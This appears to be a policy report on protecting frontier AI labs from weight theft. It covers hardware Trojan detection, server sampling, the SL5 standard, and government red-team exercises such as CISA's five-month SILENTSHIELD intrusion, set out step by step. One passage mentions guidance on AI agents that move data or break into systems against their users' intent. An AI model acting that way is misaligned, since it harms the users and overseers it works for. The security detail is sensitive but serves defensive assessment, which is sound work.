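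### Cutting chips open

Inspectors can check a chip's circuits by stripping away its layers and photographing them with a scanning electron microscope. Endres Puschner and colleagues presented one of the few public trials of this method in 2023, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports the results.

The team used chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean newer, finer processes. One member, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips, so the team had both the plans and the finished products. He could not alter finished chips, so he made small changes to the plans. His colleagues, who didn't know what he had changed or where, took several thousand images of the chips and used an algorithm to find places where chip and plan differed.

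They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The algorithm also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, about one for every 3,000 cells.

Steffen Becker, who led the research with Puschner, suggested that specialised microscopes and a clean room would improve detection. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images and concluded that better pictures would solve only part of the problem at 28 nanometres. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells did different jobs but had identical patterns of visible connections. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had pairs whose patterns were nearly identical. An improved algorithm caught every change in the original trial, but it could not reliably catch an attacker who chose cells from the identical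 pairs.

Chip designers can remove this weakness by not using those cells. In the simulated 28-nanometre processor, excluding nine types of cell worsened area, speed and power by less than 0.05 per cent each. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer match any of the cells around it. A lab that buys its accelerators can't make this change itself and would have to persuade the chip company to do it.

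The 37-out-of-40 result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on current AI accelerators. These come from processes labelled 5 nanometres or smaller, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink. The chips are also far larger. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Inspectors would also need the chip company's confidential plans, and comparing the chip with those plans would miss a Trojan already in them. The trial did not cover subtler changes to the chemical make-up of the transistors. Its results apply more directly to simple supporting chips, some of which may still come from older processes.

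Universities, chip makers and some state laboratories have suitable microscopes, and Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the trial. But the work takes many hours of skilled labour and destroys the chip, so a clean result strictly covers only the destroyed chip, and the lab has to infer that the others are like it.

### Blind trials

Nobody knows how often inspectors would miss a real implant in an AI server. A blind trial can give a rough estimate. A referee secretly makes harmless changes to some servers in a batch, such as adding a component that does nothing or loading an old but genuine firmware version. Inspectors then examine the whole batch, and the referee counts how many changes they find, how many they miss and how many untouched servers they wrongly flag. The referee removes every change before the lab uses the machines.

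Inspectors who find all 20 planted changes could still have a true detection rate as low as 86 per cent, so their result needs the same caution as 20 failed thefts by volunteer insiders. The referee should report results separately for each kind of change, because inspectors who find every extra component may still miss all the firmware changes.

A trial can cover a server's shipment as well as the server itself. A referee with permission could open a crate at a warehouse and reseal it, then see whether the lab's receiving staff notice the broken seal or the unexplained delay. Checking deliveries for these signs is a cheap defence that works against many kinds of implant.

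Fortune (2025) reports that US authorities have hidden location trackers, some as big as a smartphone and others much smaller, in shipments of AI servers they suspected were bound for China. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), smugglers now routinely check Dell and Supermicro servers for trackers and have sometimes removed them. People with a strong reason to look can evidently find hidden devices, but nobody has published how many trackers the smugglers missed.

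A state's implants may be smaller or better disguised than the referee's, so inspectors would probably do worse against an OC5 attacker than their score suggests. Nevo proposes permanent facilities for attacking AI hardware, run by either CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, or CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models. Such a facility could tamper with hardware more realistically than most private referees could.

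### How many servers to inspect

Suppose an attacker has altered 5 servers in a delivery of 10,000, and the lab inspects 300 chosen at random. Even if inspectors never miss an implant, they have only about a 14 per cent chance of finding any of the five. For N servers, of which K are altered, and a sample of n, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered server. When K is small, P is very close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^K, which in this example is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14 per cent. To raise P to 95 per cent, the lab must inspect about 4,500 servers, nearly half of the delivery.

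If inspectors recognise an altered server only with probability d, the approximation becomes 1 − (1 − dn/N)^K. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of the five altered servers.

| Servers inspected | Perfect inspection | d = 90% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14% | 13% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 38% | 23% |
| 4,500 | 95% | 93% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

If inspectors catch half of the implants, the lab would need to check about 9,000 of the 10,000 servers to reach 95 per cent. If they catch fewer than about 45 per cent, even checking every server wouldn't be enough.

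Destructive teardown is therefore impractical as the main defence against a few altered machines. At an assumed price of $300,000 per server, cutting up 4,500 would cost $1.35 billion, more than the budget RAND assumes for an OC5 operation. Teardown makes more sense against a change to the chip's design, because every chip would then contain the Trojan and a handful of teardowns may be enough to find it.

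For implants added in transit, a mediocre test of every server can beat an excellent test of a few. If a cheap test that recognises 60 per cent of altered servers were applied to all 10,000, it would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, assuming the five results are independent. But if the attacker used the same implant in all five, the test might detect either all of them or none, and the chance of finding any would be only 60 per cent. The last two columns of the table are too optimistic for the same reason. Using several different tests helps more than repeating one.

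An attacker who needs only one altered server is even harder to catch, because a random sample of 300 would include that server only 3 per cent of the time. The lab can also improve its odds by targeting its inspections. If only 500 of the servers will ever hold unencrypted weights, it can inspect all of them. It should choose those servers after delivery, so that nobody in the supply chain knows which machines will be inspected.

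### What the draft SL5 standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Testers would check that the server's main processor can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that the accelerator can prove its identity, and that it rejects firmware without a valid signature. They don't specify a sample size. The tests check whether security features work, so a chip with a Trojan elsewhere could pass.

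Other provisions in the draft call for physically inspecting critical hardware for tampering, before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Accelerators that handle the most sensitive models must detect attempts to open them and may respond by erasing their secrets. Chip companies must also protect against tampering during design and manufacture. The draft mentions the US Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source of some components, but without the government's cooperation, private companies can use it only for government contracts.

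The standard's most useful protection against implants may be its limits on what an altered server could do. Machines that hold the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and a physical device caps how much data can leave their part of the network. An implant there could not simply contact its operators as the NSA's beacon did. Connections between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so an attacker would have to compromise both. RAND similarly proposes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, for its secure data centres.

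Testing these limits is also easier than inspecting hardware. A lab can give testers full control of one server inside the protected network, as though it contained an implant, and see whether they can get a marker file out. If they can't, a missed implant is much less likely to let an attacker steal the lab's weights, though it could still corrupt a model or stop a training run.

### Who may stage an interception

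A lab can let testers open and alter a server that it owns and has received. Before delivery, the lab's consent may not be enough. The server may still belong to the maker or a distributor, depending on when the sales contract transfers ownership. The carrier holds the goods and has duties to whoever hired it. The same truck may also carry other customers' crates, which the lab has no right to let anyone touch.

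The simplest lawful arrangement is for the lab to take ownership at the factory gate and hire a carrier that agrees in writing to the test. The agreement should name the shipment, the place where the referee will open it and the person liable for any damage. An insurer may have to agree too. If the shipment crosses a border, the referee must not touch it while customs controls it, because breaking a US customs seal without authority is a federal crime.

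The maker's consent matters even when the lab owns the server. Opening the case may void the warranty, and the referee may need the maker's help to restore the firmware afterwards. A photograph of testers altering a branded server could also do real harm to the maker's reputation if it leaked without an explanation. Supermicro's shares fell by more than 40 per cent after Bloomberg's 2018 story.

If the driver knows about a test, testers learn little about whether drivers would notice a real interception. But not telling the driver can be dangerous. Tom's Hardware describes thieves ramming the escort cars of data-centre shipments, so guards might well react to an unexplained stop as if it were an armed robbery. A planned halt at a warehouse is safer than a staged hijacking, and testers can still open a crate there to see whether the lab notices.

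Governments have wider powers, but these don't automatically cover tests. The hidden trackers are the closest public precedent for covert government access to AI shipments. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Nation Thailand, cites two sources who said officials used them only in selected shipments under investigation. A lab that has asked for a security test is not a suspect. The NSA's authority to spy on foreign targets would not by itself let it alter an American lab's delivery. An agency running such a test would do best to get the same agreements as a private referee, or a law written for the purpose.

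### Why states keep implants to themselves

Inspectors would detect implants more reliably if they knew what real ones look like, and intelligence agencies are the most likely to have samples. But an agency that finds a foreign implant has reason to keep it secret, because the makers will change the design once they learn of the discovery. The agency may also use a similar technique itself, and if it taught American labs to recognise that technique, the knowledge would eventually reach its own targets. Both reasons apply to the NSA, which protects American systems and has intercepted equipment bound for others.

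A company can do little with a general warning. In 2014, Cisco knew that someone had altered network equipment but had nothing in particular to look for. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that a leaked document on the tampering named no specific products, described no implant techniques and revealed no new vulnerability.

A more extreme example comes from Bloomberg's disputed 2021 story. According to Gizmodo Australia's summary, the Pentagon found implants in its servers, kept the discovery secret and devised countermeasures that the attackers could not detect. The story may well be false, but it would be sensible for an agency to do this if it wanted to watch an intruder or feed it false information. Other users of the same servers would have stayed exposed while the secret was kept.

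Nevo notes that the US government has also withheld some of its technology for resisting tampering, and suggests that agencies license or release more of it. That would be easier than sharing implants, since a tamper-resistant case doesn't reveal which foreign operations an agency has discovered. To test whether a lab can find implants, an agency could run a blind trial in which it plants harmless copies of devices it has seen and tells the lab only how many the lab's inspectors found. Even that carries some risk, because an inspector who finds a copy learns what the original looks like.

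## What government red teams have found on other networks

Governments already attack their own networks to find weaknesses, but the people who do this are usually not the ones who break into foreign networks. Offensive units, such as those in the NSA and US Cyber Command, use tools that they try to keep secret. Government red teams work with permission, mostly use tools whose exposure would do little harm, and explain afterwards what they did. If a lab accepted a government test, a red team would probably run it, so the record of these teams is the best guide to what the lab could expect.

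The fullest public accounts come from two American bodies. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, tests federal organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure. The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) pays military red teams to attack during exercises and reports on them every year.

### Five months inside a federal organisation

CISA uses the name SILENTSHIELD for long exercises that begin without notice. In a 2024 advisory, CISA describes one it ran in 2023 against a large, unnamed civilian federal organisation. The red team imitated a state's hackers for about five months, then spent three months helping the defenders.

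The team first got in through a web server, using a known flaw in Oracle software that the organisation had left unpatched for three months. The flaw let the team run its own code on a server inside the network, where it found old backup files that any user could read. One held the scrambled password of a privileged account, which the team quickly cracked with a list of common words. The team later captured a second password from the organisation's own vulnerability scanner, and that password gave it control of every server in that part of the network.

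The team had no login for the Windows machines, so it sent phishing emails to staff who often dealt with the public, and one of them was fooled. From that person's workstation, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts had wide administrative powers, and nobody had changed their passwords for more than eight years. The team used these accounts to reach a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a Windows network, and copied every user's credentials.

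The red team could then open the organisation's most sensitive systems, which had no noticeable extra protection. It also went through one partner organisation's network to reach a machine at another. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test such routes, because the networks have different owners and legal agreements hinder testing across them.

The security team did not detect the attack in those five months. After reaching its main goals, the red team switched to more varied and often cruder methods to attract attention, and eventually it had to announce itself. A bug in one of its tools caused 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the organisation's monitoring did not flag it. If an intruder at a lab could send out 8 gigabytes a day unnoticed, a terabyte of weights would take 125 days to steal.

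Some staff and security tools had detected parts of the attack. Security software quarantined several of the red team's programs, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the servers without the security team knowing. The red team watched them investigate and moved its tools elsewhere.

The defenders were also used to internal red teams with familiar methods, and a new attacker using different methods got past nearly all their detection rules. A lab that hires the same testing firm every year could develop the same blind spot, and its improving test results would hide the problem.

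| Weakness | How the red team used it | What the organisation did |
|---|---|---|
| Too many service accounts (accounts that programs use), some with old or weak passwords | Took over servers and the Windows network | Removed over 30 per cent of the Windows service accounts and began changing the remaining passwords |
| Servers could connect freely to the internet | Controlled its tools from outside | Introduced checks to detect and block unusual outgoing connections |
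| Some accounts lay outside the system that manages identities | Logged in with those accounts to avoid its protections | Planned more monitoring in front of the most sensitive systems |
| Badly configured servers | Moved between them and stayed for months | Shut down whole clusters and rebuilt them |

During the three months of joint work, CISA did not give the defenders a list of its files and internet addresses, so they had to learn to recognise an intruder's behaviour. That skill also helps against attackers who use other tools. CISA reports that the defenders responded faster to known techniques and that new detections uncovered methods they had previously missed.

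The exercise was realistic in its length and secrecy, but the break-in required few capabilities that only states have. The team relied on publicly known techniques, an unpatched server, a phishing email and weak passwords. Its success is strong evidence that the organisation was vulnerable to attackers well below OC4, but we can infer little from it about how the same team would do against a lab that patches within days and keeps no passwords on shared drives.

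A second published test had a similar result. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports that the red team took over a domain controller and a control screen for industrial equipment at a critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for the assessment. Two published successes don't establish how often CISA's red team fails, and CISA prepares these advisories with the organisations it tested.

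A federal statute lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without an agency's permission, but a private AI lab, like the infrastructure company, would have to ask CISA for a test.

### What remains of CISA's capacity

CISA may not be able to run such an exercise at several labs now. In March 2025 the agency confirmed that it had ended some contracts, though it denied laying off its red team. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’* (2025) describes political pressure on the agency and senior officials' efforts to "refocus" its mission. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) from CSC 2.0, the successor to a congressional commission on cyber policy, warned that the country's ability to protect itself from cyber threats was stalling.

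The sizes of the red team's current staff and budget do not appear to be public. A lab would need to know how many experienced operators CISA could assign to it, for how long, and which federal tests the agency would have to delay.

### Military red teams

Before a military red team can attack the Pentagon's networks, the NSA must certify it and Cyber Command must accredit it. These steps are mainly meant to establish that the team is competent and can work on live systems without damaging them. The process does not include a rating on RAND's scale, so a certified team's skill may be anywhere from that of a good commercial firm to near OC4.

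Between 2012 and 2017, military testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested, according to a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and controlled it within a day. In another test, the team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some programme officials dismissed findings as unrealistic. GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total, partly because the tests did not cover the full range of threats.

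Later results are more mixed. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* describes tests at nine combatant commands and four military services in fiscal year 2023. Outer defences were effective at most of them, and defenders stopped more attacks than before, but red teams that got inside generally achieved their goals. DOT&E concludes that a persistent attacker will very probably get through any perimeter eventually, which supports the case for assumed-breach tests.

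Most of these exercises last only one or two weeks. DOT&E also pays for "persistent cyber operations", in which red teams explore networks slowly and hand the access they gain to the teams that attack during an exercise. One operation in 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams, with targets based on real intelligence. Few private clients would pay for that much time, and a commercial firm would have no access to the intelligence.

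According to DOT&E, commands almost always do better in their next assessment. Repeated tests might therefore help a lab too, although some of the improvement may come from defenders learning the habits of particular red teams, as defenders at the organisation CISA tested had done.

The military programme covers more than computer networks, but not every kind of attack a lab faces. DOT&E lists 50 events for 2023, including six assessments of physical security, but describes none as a test of whether staff could be recruited by an attacker.

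### Seven years of warnings about staff

DOT&E has said repeatedly that its red teams fall short of the states they imitate. Its fiscal year 2019 *Cyber Assessments* described a "widening gap" between them and warned that incomplete tests could give commanders false confidence. Two years later, the office depended on red teams run by each military service, which Breaking Defense (2022) reported lacked the people and resources to routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by near-peer states. In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E still said its ability to test against such attackers was limited.

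According to the 2023 account, the red teams had lost many of their most expert and mid-level operators over several years, and DOT&E expected rebuilding the teams to take many years and far more money. The teams also lacked a steady supply of advanced tools. Private employers offered higher salaries, a problem Federal News Network had also reported from an earlier DOT&E assessment. Some of the operators a lab might hope to borrow from the government may therefore already work for companies it can hire.

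DOT&E fills part of the gap by borrowing experts from national laboratories, universities, federally funded research centres and industry. These "master-level" operators helped test the F-35 fighter, industrial control systems and nuclear command networks in 2023. Demand for them was growing, so an AI lab would compete with those programmes for the same people.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest that the shortage has ended. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, published in March 2026, calls for more red teams, full staffing and training, and more expertise among test teams in cloud systems and in using AI for attack and defence. Those gaps would matter more at a frontier lab than on an old military network, because a lab depends on cloud systems and employs many of the world's AI experts.

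DOT&E, the office that oversees the tests, has shrunk as well. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes a GAO finding that staff cuts since May 2025 have limited the depth and breadth of its oversight. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and some remaining officers had to take on programmes outside their expertise. These cuts were to oversight staff, so they don't measure how many red-team operators remain.

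DOT&E has an interest in describing shortages because its reports also argue for more resources. But a test office gains little prestige by admitting that its own tests understate the threat, and DOT&E has made much the same admission under several administrations. The 2026 account is weaker evidence of current ability than the one for 2023 because it describes what the teams need without counting them. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a congressionally required review of the red teams as complete.

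### What the teams may not attack or imitate

Testers face limits even on government-owned networks. In its latest annual report, DOT&E lists safety restrictions and networks closed to cyber testing among the limits on its evaluations. It rated testing fully adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Many of the reasons for the lower ratings, such as poor simulations, were unrelated to hacking. But the year before, DOT&E's reasons for lower ratings included a lack of testing against all relevant threats, including cyber threats.

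The networks that control nuclear weapons have too little spare capacity to support operations and tests at the same time, so DOT&E is funding a virtual copy of some older parts for red teams to attack. A lab could let testers attack a copy of its training cluster, but they would miss any shortcuts or forgotten accounts that exist only on the original.

Cloud providers have been another obstacle. In 2023 DOT&E could not independently test the commercial clouds to which the Pentagon was moving classified data, because it had limited access to the providers' proprietary infrastructure, even though the Pentagon's main cloud contracts and recent legislation both called for such tests. If even the Pentagon could not get adequate access, a single AI lab would be unwise to assume that its provider will agree to testing.

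Intelligence agencies also classify much of what they know about advanced attackers so highly that DOT&E's assessors cannot fully reproduce those attackers' methods. DOT&E has been working with the NSA and other agencies to get more of this information. Until it does, a government red team may imitate an outdated or incomplete version of a foreign intelligence service, even if analysts in the same government track that service.

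The red teams have no general access to their own government's offensive tools. DOT&E assesses a small share of the cyber weapons that the military develops, and most never go through formal operational testing. It funds separate tools for the red teams, including one that alters how existing attack programs look so that antivirus software is less likely to detect them. That tool doesn't give the teams previously unknown flaws to exploit.

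### Why offensive units keep their exploits out of tests

An offensive unit could give a red team one of its zero-days, but a useful test tends to expose whatever the attackers use. CISA's team left system logs intact so that the defenders could reconstruct the attack, and the defenders also examined captured programs and computer memory. If the team had used a zero-day to get in, the same investigation might have revealed it, and the software's maker could then have issued a patch that also protected the offensive unit's foreign targets.

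The risk of exposing an exploit grows with each test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit gives an agency access to 30 foreign targets and each test has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. After tests at five labs, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, so the agency would lose access to about 12 targets on average. The agency would bear most of the harm from tests that mainly benefit the labs.

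An investigation could show defenders the unit's exploit, how it hides its traffic, which servers it uses and how its operators behave once inside. A foreign service that had already broken into the lab could watch the test and learn the same things. During its joint work with defenders, CISA's team considered that real intruders might be present and checked whether suspicious events came from its own activity or someone else's.

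Agencies take similar risks in real operations, but those operations bring in intelligence, and the unit can erase logs, avoid well-defended targets and leave without explaining itself. A lab's investigators would have copies of the logs, excellent analysts and a strong reason to find out how the testers got in. These differences weaken the argument that agencies should take the same risks for a lab whose models matter to national security.

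An agency could risk less by using an exploit that it already plans to disclose or that will soon stop working. It could also have its operators attack with ordinary tools and a simulated zero-day. Either would test the lab against some of an offensive unit's skill without using the unit's most valuable secrets. Neither would be a full OC5 attack, and the agency should say so when it reports the results.

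### Enough testers for several labs?

Exercises as long as SILENTSHIELD would quickly use up the available red teams. An eight-month exercise at each of five labs every year would take 40 team-months, or more than three teams working all year. The Pentagon's entire programme of persistent operations, which supported seven combatant commands, used three teams in 2023.

Even then, each test would be much smaller than a major state operation. Ten people working for eight months put in about 6.7 person-years, which is twice the effort of an OC3 crime syndicate but only 1/15 of an OC4 operation and 1/300 of an OC5 operation. Experience and intelligence could make each hour more productive, but no published exercise shows an American red team sustaining an attack at OC5 strength.

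Government teams still have advantages that a lab can't easily buy, including security clearances, some access to intelligence and experience of attacking without notice for months. The SILENTSHIELD exercise shows how much these teams can find without secret exploits, at least on a poorly defended network. A lab that has already fixed such problems should ask which operators will come, what they have attacked before and which tools they have permission to use. It can't learn any of this just from knowing that a red team works for the government, even if the team comes from one of the agencies that various proposals would send to test AI labs.

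## Proposals and orders for agencies to assess AI labs

The US government's published policy is to help AI labs protect themselves if they want help. That help may include exercises that test their defences, but no agency appears to have announced one at a frontier lab. Nevo made the most direct proposal for such tests in 2025, calling for the government to run a regular programme of test attacks.

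### Quarterly "live-fire" exercises

Nevo wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion, social engineering and insider credentials. He does not divide the work among the agencies. Presumably the NSA and Cyber Command would do most of the hacking, while the CIA would contribute its experience of recruiting people and entering places secretly.

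The lab would then have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. Otherwise it could ignore the report. Nevo thinks labs have too little reason to spend on security, because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind their rivals if they alone spent heavily. But he doesn't set a deadline for repairs or say who would check them.

The exercises are part of a wider two-to-three-year "sprint" that would also speed up security clearances for key industry staff. An agency could then explain a classified finding to the engineers who have to fix the problem.

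Nevo does not discuss whether a lab could refuse an exercise. The answer affects who could take part, since the National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and internal-security functions. Lawyers would have to decide whether a CIA team could legally break into an office in San Francisco, even with the lab's permission.

He also gives no cost for the exercises, but RAND's figures allow a rough estimate. Quarterly exercises at five labs would mean 20 a year. If ten people worked on each for the full three months, each exercise would take 2.5 person-years, less than an OC3 crime syndicate would put in. To match the effort of one OC4 operation at each lab every year, the agencies would need 500 operators. That would cost $50 million a year at RAND's budget for an OC4 operation, or $270 million at an assumed private tester's rate of $300 an hour.

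Quarterly exercises would keep up with a lab's changing systems better than an annual one, but they would be too short to show whether the lab detects a slow intruder. An agency could instead run one long exercise a year, with short checks whenever the lab opens a new data centre.

The proposal also doesn't say who would see the results besides the agencies and the lab.

### Partnerships under NSPM-11

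President Trump took a voluntary approach in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The aim is to help secure the most advanced American AI. A partnership may include:

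- intelligence about threats
- joint AI red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that for defence contractors

Because all of these are optional, an agency could form a partnership without attacking anything. The memorandum also doesn't define "AI red-team exercises", which could mean attacks on a lab's defences or tests of its models. The word "joint" suggests that the company's staff would take part, in which case the exercise might not show whether they would notice a secret attack.

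Section 4(c) specifically mentions distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that in April the White House had accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. A distiller can use the same public service as paying customers, so an agency could help a company block distillation without learning whether an intruder could reach the model's weights.

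The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. No agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c), although an unannounced one could exist. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, due by early September, which may contain further instructions.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how government could strengthen labs' security, describes several ways government could help vet staff. The most thorough is a background investigation for a security clearance, followed by continuing checks of criminal, financial and terrorism databases. Only US citizens could receive a clearance, which would exclude many AI researchers. Investigators could still check foreign staff for ties to intelligence services, but they would need new legal authority.

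In the simplest version, a lab would submit names for screening and an agency would answer only pass or fail. The government once screened chemical plant workers in a similar way, and found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. For AI labs, Mitch and colleagues warn of privacy problems, high costs and an existing backlog of federal background investigations.

NSPM-11 may eventually produce better test methods too. Section 5(f) gave the NSA director and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI for national-security use, including checks on high-security systems. The methods go to White House officials first, and some may remain classified. A public version could give private assessors a common method, at least for the parts that do not depend on secret techniques.

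### What Executive Order 14409 orders

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), three days before NSPM-11. The order concerns how well AI models can hack and does not require any test of a lab's defences.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

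The NSA could use the scores to decide which labs' defences to examine first, since models that hack well are more valuable to a thief, but the order does not direct it to.

The order may also make labs safer indirectly. It creates a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can find software flaws and coordinate patches. Labs that use the patched software would benefit. But the clearinghouse doesn't deal with a lab's own mistakes, such as a forgotten copy of the weights.

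The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that the review of models could miss a lot if major developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order requires protections against hacking and insiders while the government has access to a model, but these cover the government's handling of the model, not the developer's own network.

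### What agencies and Congress have done since

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency was taking a key role in the voluntary model-testing programme, but the official did not name the companies involved. Earlier that month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these measures concern labs' defences.

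The agencies' most visible joint work since then is guidance on a different danger, AI agents that take harmful actions their users did not intend, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into systems. The NSA (2026), which wrote the guidance with CISA and the Commerce Department's CAISSI, announced it in October. Executive Gov describes ten voluntary practices, including shutting down the unwanted behaviour and notifying the government. A lab that followed them would be better at containing its own agents, and some of the same monitoring might catch a human intruder, but the lab's defences would still not have been tested against one.

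Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. Its leader, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, said afterwards that state and commercial spying on AI companies were both real. Days earlier, prosecutors had accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an office where staff often held confidential meetings. The allegation has not been proven, but it describes a kind of spying that a network test would not detect. An agency could test for it fairly cheaply by planting a harmless device and seeing whether the lab finds it.

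The force builds on a voluntary accord that Trump and technology leaders signed on 29 September. The accord provides for outside audits of the companies' internal controls. These audits would produce evidence about security against OC4 or OC5 attackers only if the auditors also had permission to imitate such attackers and staff who could do it.

Congress has mostly considered guidance and purchasing rules. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries. The NSA would consult developers, but the bill would not order it to attack their systems.

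Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft, tampering and insiders. The Pentagon can impose these standards on contractors, but a company that sells nothing to the Pentagon would not have to comply.

The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers security testing of frontier models. Like the executive order, both concern tests of models. A law on testing labs' defences by attacking them would need rules that model tests don't, covering consent, suppliers and custody of the findings.

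### Comparing the candidates

The table covers the main public bodies that might assess a lab, along with FFRDCs, the non-profit research centres that work mainly for a US government sponsor. Each would still need consent from a lab's suppliers before attacking their systems.

| Candidate | Ability | Authority over a private lab | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Runs foreign intelligence operations and certifies military red teams | Needs the lab's consent | Wants access to the labs' models and has a stake in keeping some flaws secret | No public figure for staff it could spare |
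| CISA | Has attacked large networks for months at a time | Needs the lab's consent | No foreign-intelligence mission, but subject to political pressure | Cuts in 2025; current red-team size not public |
| CAISSI | Evaluates models, including their hacking skill | Voluntary agreements with labs | Also the industry's main contact for model testing | More than 40 model evaluations by May 2026; no known network red team |
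| FBI | Counterintelligence and undercover work | Can investigate suspected crimes; a test needs consent | May have to prosecute people it catches | Tests would compete with real investigations |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Access to intelligence on state attackers | Needs the lab's consent | Part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency | No public figure for lab tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Builds cyber ranges and tests models on them | Voluntary agreements with labs | A government body that relies on labs for access | No public record of attacks on labs' live networks |
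| EU bodies | Regulatory expertise; member states hold most intelligence capabilities | Can enforce the AI Act's security duties | Little stake in American intelligence work, but some in European industry | No known team for attacks at OC4 or OC5 |
| FFRDCs | Specialists who already help with difficult military tests | Need consent, or a sponsor with authority | Few commercial interests, but dependent on the sponsor | Depends on the sponsor's money and other work |

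The NSA has the strongest case for being able to do the testing, but ability alone doesn't make its verdict credible. CISA has a better public record of attacking unfamiliar networks and explaining what it found. Its main problem is capacity. Mitch and colleagues say that efficiency reviews in early 2025 reduced its red-team staff, though CISA denied layoffs.

CAISSI has the closest public relationship with the labs. When it was still called CAISI, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements allow tests in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part. They cover tests of models, but CAISSI could negotiate similar terms for testing the labs' defences and leave the simulated attacks to CISA or the NSA.

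An arrangement like that might also reduce confusion. Mitch and colleagues interviewed an industry expert who said companies already find it hard to know which agency to approach. They recommend a single contact for the labs, and think CISA or the NSA may be better suited than CAISI to work that depends on intelligence.

The EU has the clearest legal power of any candidate. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate models, and fine companies that break the rules. However, "adequate" does not mean SL5, and the power to evaluate a model does not clearly include the power to break into a network. Still, the Commission could ask a lab for evidence from a red team, which no American agency can do under the 2026 order or memorandum.

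The FBI would be more useful as a partner than as the lead assessor. Its officers could design a realistic recruitment scenario, and they would know what to do if a test uncovered a real spy.

### The NSA's services to defence contractors

The NSA already provides free services that help protect private defence contractors. Section 4(c) offers labs similar technical support, so these services are a model for how a partnership might begin.

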